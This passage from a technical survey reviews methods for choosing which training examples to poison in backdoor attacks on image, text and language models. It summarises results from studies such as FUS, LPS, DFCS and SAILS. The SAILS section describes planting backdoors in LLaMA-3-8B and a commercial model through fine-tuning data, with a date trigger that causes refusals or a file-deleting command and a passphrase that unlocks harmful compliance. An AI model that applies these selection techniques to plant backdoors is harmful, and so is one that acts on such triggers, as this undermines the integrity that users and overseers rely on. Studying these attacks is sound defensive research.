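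The procedure ends with a refill, so half of the final pool is new examples that the attacker has never scored. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, tested a version in which the attacker drops a shrinking share of examples, reaching a tenth by the last round. This version raised the average success rate from 91.6% to 92.3% across 16 training set-ups.

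The table compares FUS with random choice on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, which has ten of ImageNet's classes. "White-box" here means the attacker knows the design of the victim's network and its training settings. The last column shows how much less poisoned data FUS needs for the same success rate.

| Dataset | Setting | Gain in success rate | Poisoned data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | White-box | 2 to 5 points | 25% to 53% |
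| ImageNet-10 | White-box | 4 to 5 points | 26% to 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 1 to 6 points | 14% to 59% |
| ImageNet-10 | Black-box | 1 to 8 points | 9% to 49% |

The white-box comparison gives both methods the same computing time, setting the best of three FUS runs against the best of 30 random sets.

The reductions in poisoned examples look much larger than the gains in success rate because extra examples add little once an attack works well. With FUS on CIFAR-10, going from 500 poisoned examples to 750 raised the success rate from 92.1% to 96.6%, but going from 1,500 to 1,750 raised it only from 99.0% to 99.1%. When the success rate is already high, a selection method that raises it by one or two points can therefore reduce the number of poisoned examples needed by hundreds.

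FUS tends to pick examples from classes that resemble the target. When the target label was "truck", it picked more automobiles than anything else. But random sets with the same mix of classes did about as well as ordinary random sets, with average success rates of 95.8% and 95.7%, so FUS's advantage must come from the particular images it picks.

### Training against the hardest examples

FUS is slow because it trains a new model in every round. The learnable poisoning sample selection strategy (LPS) of Zhu and colleagues trains one surrogate and changes the poisoned set as training proceeds. Let mᵢ be 1 if the attacker poisons example i and 0 otherwise. If x̃ᵢ is the example with the trigger, t is the target label, θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ is the loss on one example, the loss on the whole training set is:

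L(θ, m) = average over all i of [(1 − mᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + mᵢ · ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), t)]

LPS treats the choice of examples as a contest between θ and m:

minimise over θ the maximum over m of L(θ, m)

Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, and selection adjusts m to raise it. The reasoning is that if a model can learn the backdoor from the hardest examples, the trigger should also work on easier ones.

LPS alternates between the two. It trains the surrogate for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, and then scores every candidate outside the target class:

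score = ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), t) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

LPS poisons the highest-scoring examples, taking the same share from each class, and repeats the process 15 times. Suppose two images each have a loss of 2.0 with the trigger and the target label. If their losses on the clean versions are 0.1 and 1.5, subtracting these gives scores of 1.9 and 0.5, so LPS ranks the first image higher. It therefore tends to choose images that the surrogate classifies confidently when clean and does not yet assign to the target class when the trigger is added. The search takes 15 epochs of training, compared with 600 for ten rounds of FUS at 60 epochs each.

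The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and the larger ResNet-34 as the target.

| Trigger | Examples poisoned | Random choice | FUS | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| BadNets | 108 | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| BadNets | 432 | 89.2% | 90.1% | 91.6% |
| Blended | 27 | 8.9% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Blended | 108 | 50.7% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
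| Blended | 432 | 89.5% | 92.1% | 97.5% |

LPS helps most when the attacker poisons 108 examples. With 27, there is too little poisoned data for the model to learn the trigger reliably, whichever examples the attacker picks. With 432, choosing examples at random already works most of the time.

FUS does less well in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in Xia and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Xia and colleagues added poisoned copies to the training set and kept the originals, while Zhu and colleagues replaced the originals. Zhu and colleagues also report that, at a poisoning rate of 0.306%, examples with few forgetting events produced backdoors that generalised better, which contradicts the rule behind FUS. When poisoned data are scarce, an example that the model keeps forgetting may be one it fails to learn.

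Much of LPS's advantage over FUS comes from how it spreads the poisoning budget across classes. It takes no examples from the target class and an equal share from every other class. When Zhu and colleagues removed these two rules, the success rate with 108 BadNets examples fell from 80.6% to 71.5%, compared with 68.0% for FUS. Across four triggers, the two rules accounted for between 35% and 72% of LPS's lead over FUS.

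### Choosing without a trial attack

FUS and LPS both try the attack on a surrogate model first, so the examples they choose may depend on how the attacker trains that model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, found that FUS usually became less effective when the victim used a different network, optimiser or way of randomly altering the training images. FUS still beat random choice in all 48 combinations of four triggers, three networks and four optimiser settings that they tested on CIFAR-10.

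Their proxy attack-free strategy (PFS) replaces the rehearsal with a feature extractor, a trained network E that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The attacker adds the trigger to every candidate and measures how much the description changes, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = cos(E(x), E(x′))

A value near 1 means the trigger hardly changes the description. The clean and poisoned versions then look almost the same to a network but carry different labels, so the model has to rely on the trigger to tell them apart. To poison 500 examples, PFS keeps the 5,000 with the highest similarity and picks 500 of these at random.

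Li, Sun and colleagues found that poisoning the 500 most similar images worked better than poisoning the 500 least similar, but worse than poisoning 500 random ones. They attribute the shortfall against random selection to a lack of variety among the most similar images. Similarity is therefore useful for ruling out poor candidates, but not for ranking the good ones.

PFS beat random choice in all 72 combinations of trigger, network and image alteration on CIFAR-10, by an average of 4.4 to 8.0 points depending on the trigger. It beat FUS in 63 of them. PFS took 17 seconds to select examples, or 562 including training the extractor, compared with 9,150 for FUS. An attacker can also reuse the extractor for other triggers, while FUS must be rerun for each one.

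Li, Xia and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They looked at how much the trigger changes the gradient of the loss:

γ(x) = ‖∇L(x + q) − ∇L(x)‖

A low value means the loss surface is fairly smooth between the clean and poisoned versions. Poisoning the 500 examples with the lowest values again worked worse than random choice, but poisoning a random 500 from the lowest 5,000 worked better than both random choice and FUS.

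FUS++, an improved version of FUS, first uses γ to narrow the candidates and then applies FUS, which cuts the number of rounds from 15 to two. It needed 50% to 65% less poisoned data than random selection in the white-box setting, and about 20% to 60% less in the black-box setting. It was less reliable when the poisoning rate was low and the victim used a different optimiser.

FUS++ also beat random choice on news articles with an added trigger word, on environmental sound recordings with a mark in the corner of the spectrogram, and on a model that estimates people's ages. The age model outputs a number instead of a label, so Li, Xia and colleagues could not count wrong labels and instead added up every increase in an example's loss from one epoch to the next.

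### When high scorers repeat each other

The main objection to scoring examples one by one is that the model may learn the same thing from all the highest-scoring examples. Suppose that three poisoned photographs, A, B and C, produce success rates of 10%, 9% and 6% when used alone. An attacker choosing two photographs by their individual scores would pick A and B. But if A and B are nearly identical, they might reach only 11% together, while A and C reach 16%.

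PFS and FUS++ reduce this problem with a random draw, and LPS with equal shares for each class. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, address it directly. Their August 2026 method, distributional feature coverage sample selection (DFCS), works as follows:

1. Remove the target class, and use a public pretrained network to describe every remaining image.
2. Scale each description to length 1.
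3. Divide the descriptions into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around k centres.
4. Poison the image closest to each centre.

The number of clusters equals the number of examples the attacker may poison, so the attacker poisons one example from each cluster. The selection does not depend on the trigger or the victim's network.

Yang and colleagues tested DFCS with BadNets and Blended on three image datasets, a total of six settings with 20 to 150 poisoned images each. DFCS had the highest average success rate in every setting and a mean of 96.30% across all six. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 2.38 to 8.71 percentage points and averaged 4.60. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a model with no backdoor.

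The table shows what each method needs, with times and success rates from Yang and colleagues' tests. They did not test LPS.

| Method | Training needed for selection | Uses the trigger | Time on CIFAR-10 | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | No | Under 1 second | 83.4% |
| FUS | A full run per round | Yes | 3,542 seconds | 87.6% |
| LPS | 15 epochs | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
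| PFS | None with a public extractor | Yes | 43 seconds | 88.2% |
| DFCS | None with a public extractor | No | 21 seconds | 96.3% |

These success rates can't be compared with those from other studies. Using BadNets on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues reached a success rate of 81% with 20 random images, while Zhu and colleagues reached less than 1% with 27. The studies probably used triggers of different strength or trained their models differently, and such differences can affect the success rate far more than the choice of images.

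In control experiments with 20 images on CIFAR-10, DFCS did 10.96 points better than random sets with the same mix of classes. It also did 7.40 points better than a version that picked a random image from each cluster instead of the one nearest the centre. The advantage of DFCS therefore comes from choosing a typical image in each cluster as well as from spreading the budget across clusters.

Choosing too varied a set of images can lower the attack's success rate. Yang and colleagues also tried k-center, a clustering method designed to leave no image far from a chosen one. It therefore favours unusual images at the edges of the data, and its success rate was only about 51%, well below that of random choice. k-means instead minimises the average squared distance, so it concentrates on regions that contain many images.

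Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for DFCS. Each poisoned example pushes the model's weights in some direction during training. They compare the average push from the chosen examples with the average push that poisoning every candidate would produce, and show that for a small change in the weights:

difference ≤ A · √Δ + M · Γ

Δ is the average squared distance from each candidate to the nearest chosen example. Γ measures how unequally the candidates are divided among the chosen examples. A and M depend on the model. A limits how quickly the effect of poisoning can change between similar images, and M is the largest effect of poisoning any chosen image. DFCS had the lowest average Δ and Γ of the 11 selection methods measured.

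The argument shows that a representative set imitates the effect of poisoning everything, but such a set may not be the best one, because another could push the model harder than the average. The evidence that DFCS beats other methods comes from the experiments, which cover only image classifiers at a few fixed budgets.

DFCS still worked when the victim's training changed, but less well. With 20 BadNets images on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 92.6% to 98.3% across several set-ups with stochastic gradient descent, a common training algorithm, and 86.3% to 91.8% with another algorithm, Adam. The success rate was 89.7% against a classifier based partly on transformers.

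### Searching for the best set

DFCS estimates which sets will work from the layout of the clean data. An attacker with more computing time can instead train models on many different sets and learn which combinations work. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, September 2026) applies this approach to backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The attacker poisons the data for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task.

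Researchers studied three backdoors. In the first, a date in the prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests. In the second, the same date makes it output a command that deletes files. In the third, a passphrase makes it agree to harmful requests. Within each setting, they kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which poisoned examples they used.

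Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a set S as a sum:

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 otherwise, aᵢ is its individual effect, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of using i and j together. In the example with three photographs, if c is zero, b is −8 points for the pair A and B and zero for the pair A and C. A positive b means that two examples have a greater effect together than the sum of their individual effects. Scoring examples one by one leaves out every b, however accurately the attacker measures the individual effects.

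The examples interacted strongly in the refusal backdoor. Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most, and the success rate rose from 0% with two examples to 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the single best example reached 0%.

Their search method, SAILS, works as follows:

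1. Pick 500 sets at random, fine-tune the model on each, and measure the loss on prompts that contain the trigger.
2. Train a small language model to predict that loss from the text of the poisoned examples.
3. Use it to score 500,000 new sets.
4. Fine-tune the target on ten of these, eight with the best scores and two chosen at random.
5. Add the results to the small model's training data, and repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

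SAILS then returns the tested set with the best measured result, so the prediction only has to be accurate enough that the attacker tests at least one good set.

Muhamed and colleagues compared SAILS with influence methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each training example would help the attack. TRAK is one such method. A version of TRAK that also compares the model's internal representations of the examples was the strongest on average. The table gives success rates for poisoned sets of two to five examples.

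| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Extended TRAK | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% |
| Extended TRAK | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |

SAILS beat the strongest influence baselines by an average of 30 points, but those baselines had only ten runs each. When extended TRAK also had 1,500 runs, the average gap was 21 points, and TRAK did no better on average than the best of 1,500 random sets.

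Optimising an individual score too hard can weaken the attack. In a test on SmolLM-360M, a much smaller language model, Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 900 to 50,000. The TRAK scores of the chosen examples rose, but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The same change raised the success rate of SAILS from 60% to 68%. However, when they rewrote poisoned examples for LLaMA to raise their TRAK scores, the success rate rose from 38% to 69% for the refusal backdoor and stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two.

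Adding a penalty for similar examples improved TRAK, but how much it closed the gap with SAILS depended on the task. In tests with nine poisoned examples and longer training, TRAK with the penalty reached 76% on refusal, close to the 80% for SAILS. On the command backdoor it reached 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS, so variety alone does not explain which sets of examples work.

A search with 1,500 small runs takes about 76 hours on one graphics processor, and Muhamed and colleagues put the cost at roughly $75 to $150. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. With 200 runs through a commercial fine-tuning service, SAILS reached 72% against Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, while the best random set reached 46%.

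The chosen sets can lose their advantage when the model or the amount of clean data changes. Sets optimised for LLaMA-3-8B beat random ones on only six of nine other models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, and on four of nine for the command backdoor. Doubling the amount of clean data brought the success rate to 0% under the training method used in the search, although some runs with another common method still reached 71%. Muhamed and colleagues optimised the sets for success but not for concealment.

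### From language models to classifiers

Redundancy is also a problem for classifiers because the formula for R(S) does not depend on the type of model. Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this. The 500 highest-ranked images were worse than 500 random ones by two measures, and DFCS beat every method that scored images individually.

The range from 3% to 80% is less likely to carry over to classifiers. The language-model attacks used between two and nine poisoned examples, so replacing one could change the result completely. Attacks on classifiers usually use dozens or hundreds, and large random sets tend to resemble each other. Chance can still matter a lot with small sets. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, random sets of 23 images had a mean success rate of 68.3%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points over five runs.

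Muhamed and colleagues did not test SAILS on a classifier. SAILS predicts the results with a small language model that takes text as input, so an attack on images or sensor recordings would need a different predictor. One of their alternatives, a simple regression on numerical descriptions of the examples, worked about as well, which suggests that image features could replace text.

The computing time is harder to justify. If Yang and colleagues ran FUS for the standard ten rounds, each training run on CIFAR-10 took about six minutes, and 1,500 runs would take about six days. DFCS takes 21 seconds and succeeds 98.3% of the time with 20 BadNets images, so a longer search could add at most 1.7 points there. It could add more where DFCS succeeds less often, such as against victims that train with Adam.

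## Choosing training examples when labels must stay correct

Dirty-label poisoning leaves visibly mislabelled examples in the training set, such as a photograph of a ship labelled "airplane". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily a defender could find such images. They hid 100 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and sorted the whole set by that classifier's loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A clean-label attacker avoids wrong labels by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class.

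### Why the model ignores the trigger

When labels must stay correct, an attacker whose target label is "airplane" can poison only images of airplanes. The model can learn the label from the wings and the sky, so training on these images does little to make it rely on the trigger. In Turner and colleagues' tests, 75 mislabeled images were enough for a very effective backdoor. With correct labels, poisoning 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, gave a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

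With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, a training step raises the score for an example's label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. For a typical airplane image with p = 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01. For an odd-looking one with p = 0.30, it is 0.70, so the increase is 70 times as large. This larger increase also strengthens the link between the label and everything in the image, including the trigger.

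In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute the weakness of clean-label attacks partly to "antagonistic effects" from the image's true features. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) describes a related problem, entanglement, in which the network labels a poisoned example using both the trigger and the ordinary features instead of the trigger alone.

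Turner and colleagues solved the problem by making the images harder to classify. Before adding the trigger, they either perturbed each image with PGD or used a generative model to blend it slightly towards another class. With 75 perturbed images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. An attacker can get a similar effect by choosing images that are already hard to classify.

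### Three scores for hard examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed three ways to find hard examples. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean, fully labelled dataset and gives each target-class example one of these scores:

- **Forgetting events:** how often the surrogate forgets the example's label during training, as in FUS but counted on unaltered examples with their correct labels.
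- **Loss:** −log p, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label.
- **Gradient norm:** the length of the gradient of that loss with respect to the surrogate's weights, which measures how strongly the example would change the model in one training step.

The attacker then poisons the examples with the highest scores.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the three scores on CIFAR-10 in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 500 images, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. The third trigger in the table reduces the number of shades of blue in the image, a change that is hard to see.

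| Trigger | Random choice | Loss | Gradient norm | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.2% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 71.7% |
| Blended | 53.4% | 59.4% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Fewer shades of blue | 1.4% | 28.0% | 38.3% | 74.4% |

The choice of examples matters most for the faint trigger, which hardly works on random images. It matters less when the attacker poisons much of the class. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, BadNets succeeded 7.5% of the time with 100 random images and 59.4% with the 100 most forgotten. With 250 images, it succeeded 51.5% of the time with random images and 79.7% with the most forgotten.

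Small differences in these results mean little, because the random baseline is unstable. BadNets with 500 random images reached 37.2% in one test but 20.5% in another test in the same paper. Still, selecting by forgetting events beat selecting by either of the other two scores by at least 11 percentage points with every trigger on CIFAR-10.

### An attacker who has only one class

All three scores require a surrogate trained on every class, and an attacker who supplies only part of a dataset can't build one. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has only the target-class examples and knows nothing about the victim's model. For example, each user of a face-recognition system might provide photographs of only their own face.

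Their main method looks for unusual images:

1. Use a public pretrained network, as in DFCS, to get a description z of each target-class image.
2. Measure the distance between two images as d = 1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).
3. Score each image by its average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the class.
4. Poison the images with the highest scores.

The score is one minus an image's average cosine similarity to its neighbours, so an image with an average of 0.6 scores 0.4 and ranks above one with an average of 0.9, which scores 0.1. This ranks unusual images higher, but they are not always hard. On the airplane class, the correlation between this score and a measure of difficulty that uses all ten classes was 0.50.

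The second method requires a collection of unrelated images. The attacker trains a surrogate model to distinguish the target class from these images and poisons the target-class examples with the highest loss.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the victim model. The three columns of results are for poisoning 5%, 10% and 20% of the target class, or 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the training set. The SIG trigger adds a faint wave pattern to the image.

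| Trigger | Choice of examples | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 30.8% | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| BadNets | Pretrained network | 86.2% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| BadNets | Unrelated images | 82.3% | 80.8% | 91.4% |
| Blended | Random | 28.9% | 37.6% | 44.3% |
| Blended | Pretrained network | 44.6% | 52.9% | 66.5% |
| Blended | Unrelated images | 43.0% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
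| SIG | Random | 50.3% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| SIG | Pretrained network | 76.4% | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| SIG | Unrelated images | 72.9% | 79.1% | 87.2% |

With BadNets, 250 images chosen using the pretrained network worked better than 1,000 random ones, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Selection also helped when the attacker had access to only a fifth of the class. In that case, SIG succeeded 68.9% of the time with chosen images and 45.3% with random ones.

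The gains were smaller on other datasets. On road signs, selecting which 150 of the 1,500 images in a class to poison raised the success rate from 5.8% to 10.9% for BadNets and from 48.1% to 57.1% for SIG. The version of the second method that keeps the unrelated images in their 200 original classes did worse than random choice in all six tests with Blended and SIG against a VGG-19 model. On faces, the attacker had 322 training photographs of one person. Poisoning a fifth of them with SIG gave a success rate of 24.9%, compared with 13.2% for random choice, and poisoning half gave 62.1%, compared with 29.3%.

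Nguyen and colleagues also compared their first method with choosing images by their loss on a surrogate trained on all ten classes. With 500 images, their method did better on BadNets (91.7% against 87.6%), worse on Blended (52.9% against 58.2%) and about the same on SIG. They list 66.5% for Blended in this comparison, but that is their method's result with 1,000 images. Overall, the method roughly matches choosing by loss while using far less data. In tests by Wu, Sun and colleagues, choosing by forgetting events did much better than choosing by loss, so an attacker with the full dataset probably still has an advantage.

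### Choosing examples and triggers together

Wu, Sun and colleagues improve on forgetting events by also considering which wrong label the surrogate gives. They count how often the surrogate confuses target-class images with each of the other classes, and give less weight to the common confusions. For example, suppose the surrogate forgets airplanes 1,000 times, labeling them as birds 900 times and as trucks 100 times. If each class's weight is 1 minus its share of these errors, a bird label counts 0.1 and a truck label counts 0.9. An airplane forgotten five times and labeled a bird each time then scores 0.5, while one forgotten twice and labeled a truck both times scores 1.8.

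Taking logarithms of the counts makes the weights more equal, and squaring the counts makes the weights less equal. The best choice depends on the trigger. For a Blended trigger covering the whole 32 × 32 image, squaring raised the success rate from 70.5% with forgetting events alone to 84.9%. For one covering a 20 × 20 area, the best weighting raised the rate only from 66.8% to 70.7%.

The attacker can also adapt the trigger to the images. People are less sensitive to changes in blue, so Wu, Sun and colleagues shift more of the trigger into the blue channel. They then look for images that hide it, such as ones already dark where a black patch will go. The table gives success rates with 500 poisoned images.

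| What the attacker changes | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Hard examples | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Recoloured trigger | 38.7% | 60.5% |
| Hard examples and recoloured trigger | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Both, using images that hide the trigger | 77.7% | 77.5% |

Choosing hard examples raises the attack's success rate more than recolouring the trigger does. For BadNets, choosing hard examples adds 49.6 points, recolouring adds 18.2, and doing both adds 65.7, which is close to the sum of the separate gains. For Blended, the combined gain of 30.7 points is somewhat larger than the sum of the separate gains, 24.3. Choosing images that hide the trigger lowers the success rate by 7 to 9 points, because the images that hide it best are not always the hardest.

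Selection also strengthens triggers designed for clean-label attacks. *Narcissus*, by Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023), optimises the trigger using target-class examples and public images from other sources. Wu, Sun and colleagues combined it with their selection method and reached a 96.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images. Nguyen and colleagues' test shows the effect of selection more clearly. With 25 images, Narcissus succeeded 13.1% of the time on easy examples, 56.2% on random ones and 89.7% on hard ones. The gain was smaller on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where random examples gave 90.4% and hard ones 95.8%.

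### Text classifiers

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested hard examples on two sets of film reviews (IMDB and SST2) and a set of comments labelled as hateful or clean. They poisoned 2% of the training data with one of four triggers: an added sentence, a meaningless word such as "cf", a biblical writing style, or a fixed sentence structure.

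Their surrogate is BERT, a small language model that they trained further on each dataset. It gives each target-class text a probability p of having its correct label, and the attacker uses one of three rules:

- **Minimum** picks the texts with the lowest p.
- **Above50** picks the texts with the lowest p among those at or above 50%, which the surrogate only just labels correctly.
- **Below50** picks the texts with the highest p among those at or below 50%, which the surrogate only just gets wrong.

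Across 48 combinations of dataset, trigger and victim model, the average success rate was 42.2% for random choice, 67.7% for Minimum, 55.2% for Above50 and 53.1% for Below50. Minimum had the highest rate in 24 of the 48 combinations.

The average overstates Minimum's lead. The attack never succeeded in six of the random-choice runs, where clean accuracy was exactly 86.0% on the comments or 49.9% on SST2. These models had probably learned to give every text the same label, so the attack's failure on them is weak evidence about the choice of examples. Leaving out those six combinations reduces the lead from 25.5 points to 19.5.

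Nearly all the gain came from the three victim models that are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their average success rate rose from 37% to 70%, while the rate for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, rose only from 58% to 61%. A mismatch between surrogate and victim doesn't seem to explain the LSTM's small gain. With the added sentence on IMDB, an LSTM victim mislabelled about 16% of texts whether the surrogate was BERT or another LSTM. The surrogate mattered much more when the victim was RoBERTa, a transformer. Choosing examples with BERT gave a success rate of 90.3%, compared with 5.0% when choosing with an LSTM.

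Kirci and Gursoy also compared Minimum with BITE, an attack that searches for trigger words suited to clean labels. Averaged over the four triggers, Minimum did better than BITE on both sets of film reviews and worse on the comments. This held for all three victim models.

### Why some attacks pick easy examples and others hard ones

Dirty-label attacks often use examples that are easy for the model to classify. LPS favours images that the surrogate classifies confidently when clean, and minimum-uncertainty sampling applies the same criterion to speech recordings. Clean-label attacks use examples that are hard to classify. One possible explanation is that, in both cases, the ordinary features of the chosen examples are poor evidence for the poisoned label, which leaves the trigger as the best clue.

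Let p now be the probability that a clean model gives to the target label, "airplane":

| Poisoned image | Labels | Probability of "airplane" | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical airplane | Clean | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Hard airplane | Clean | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous cat | Dirty | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Obvious cat | Dirty | 0.005 | 0.995 |

These invented numbers show how one rule, choosing examples with a low p, can favour a hard airplane and an easy cat. They also suggest why selection seems to help clean-label attacks more. With dirty labels, almost every candidate already has a low p, so ranking by p gains little. FUS gained 2 to 5 points over random choice on CIFAR-10 in the white-box setting, while the clean-label methods often gained 15 to 45. The comparison is rough, because the dirty-label attacks started from higher success rates and had less room to improve.

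Other results fit too. Turner and colleagues found that the loss on their poisoned images stayed high throughout training when they removed the trigger, so the model was relying on it. In *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2023) scored dirty-label examples by how far the model's output is from the target label:

score = ‖f(x′) − y′‖

Here x′ is the example with the trigger, f(x′) is the model's list of probabilities, and y′ is a list with 1 for the target label and 0 for the others. Poisoning the highest-scoring examples worked better than poisoning randomly chosen ones. At the lowest poisoning rate in the black-box tests, it succeeded 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 86% for random selection.

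But a low p is not enough to make an example useful for poisoning. Turner and colleagues added random noise to their images before adding the trigger. A little noise generally strengthened the attack, but a lot made it ineffective, even though it left hardly any ordinary features to predict the label. They suggest that a model trained on very noisy images learns to use the trigger only when an image has no other useful features. When the attacker later uses the trigger, it has to override clear features, such as those of a ship or a cat. The best poisoned examples may therefore be those whose features point to a different label, which could also explain why it helps to pick examples that the surrogate confuses with a variety of classes.

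If the explanation is right, loss should work at least as well as forgetting events, because it is the most direct measure of a low p. It did much worse in tests by Wu, Sun and colleagues. The timing of the measurement may be responsible, since a network trained for long enough fits even its hard examples, and their losses become small. Similarly, Wu, Han and colleagues found that their score did worse than random choice when they trained the scoring model for more than 15 epochs.

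The text results are mixed. Below50 picks harder texts than Above50, so it should do better. It did better on IMDB (74% to 61%) and slightly better on the comments (42% to 39%). On SST2 it did much worse (43% to 66%), and worse than choosing texts at random. SST2 is the smallest of the three datasets, so the surrogate may have mislabelled too few texts to fill the poisoning budget.

FUS's tendency to select automobiles when the target was "truck" is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because an automobile's ordinary features should predict "truck" better than a frog's. But that tendency did not itself improve the attack, so it is weak evidence either way. The explanation also doesn't account for the success of DFCS, which picks typical images from across the dataset without measuring p.

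Researchers could test this directly by measuring p for every image with a clean model and grouping the images by its value. They could then poison the same number from each group, with clean labels for the target class and dirty labels for the others. If the explanation is right, clean-label and dirty-label examples with similar values of p should produce similar success rates. Any remaining gap would have another cause, such as the variety of the images or the labels their features suggest.

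## Attacks that choose or reorder data without altering it

Nearly every attack described so far alters data, such as a measurement, a video frame or a patch of a training image. An attacker can also leave the data unaltered (a perturbation budget of zero) and only choose which inputs to submit, or which examples a model trains on and in what order. Inspecting individual inputs for tampering cannot detect these attacks.

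### Inputs the model already gets wrong

A classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels about 50 of every 1,000 inputs. An attacker who can choose freely among 1,000 inputs and needs no more than 50 mistakes therefore doesn't have to alter any of them. If the classifier has ten labels and its mistakes are spread evenly across them, about five of the inputs will wrongly receive whichever label the attacker wants.

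An attacker who has a copy of the model can run all 1,000 inputs in private and submit only the ones it misclassifies. Without a copy, an attacker who submits inputs in random order needs about 20 attempts to find the first misclassified input.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question research on defences using what they call the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits random unaltered inputs. They count well over fifty papers that assume the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. But every defence they surveyed sometimes fails on unaltered inputs, and many lower accuracy, which makes the test set attack more successful.

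Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. For instance, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

Many real attackers can choose what they submit:

- A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement.
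- A malware author can use any program that does the intended damage.
- A troll can upload any objectionable picture to a social media site.
- A group of people banned from a building may need to get only one member past a face-recognition camera.
- A thief can show a stolen phone anything that might unlock it.

If the camera fails to recognise each banned person 5% of the time, and these failures are independent, a group of 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one member in without a disguise. Someone who illegally streams a particular boxing match, however, has to get that match past the copyright filter and can't substitute another video.

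The relevant error rate is the classifier's error rate on the inputs the attacker wants to get through. Blocking an important email is worse than letting spam through, so designers of spam filters accept more missed spam, and a filter with 95% overall accuracy may miss more than 5% of the spam. The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. If a site bans users the first time it catches a prohibited upload, an attacker who can't predict the filter's mistakes has only one chance.

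Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with the others about how much ordinary errors matter. He argues that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM finds an error near almost any input to an undefended model, while natural mistakes may be rare and scattered. On this view, a defence can be worth some lost accuracy if attacks are common enough. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the kind of perturbation tested.

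Which side is right depends on what the attacker needs. With the 95% accurate classifier, resistance to small perturbations does not stop an attacker who wants ten mistakes from a pool of 1,000 inputs, but it matters if the attacker wants several hundred or must fool the classifier on one particular input.

### Changing the order of the training data

Most neural networks learn from small groups of examples called batches. After each batch, the training algorithm changes the model's weights θ using the average gradient of the loss on that batch:

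new θ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η controls the step size. Training normally draws batches at random, so that each batch's gradient roughly matches the average for the whole dataset.

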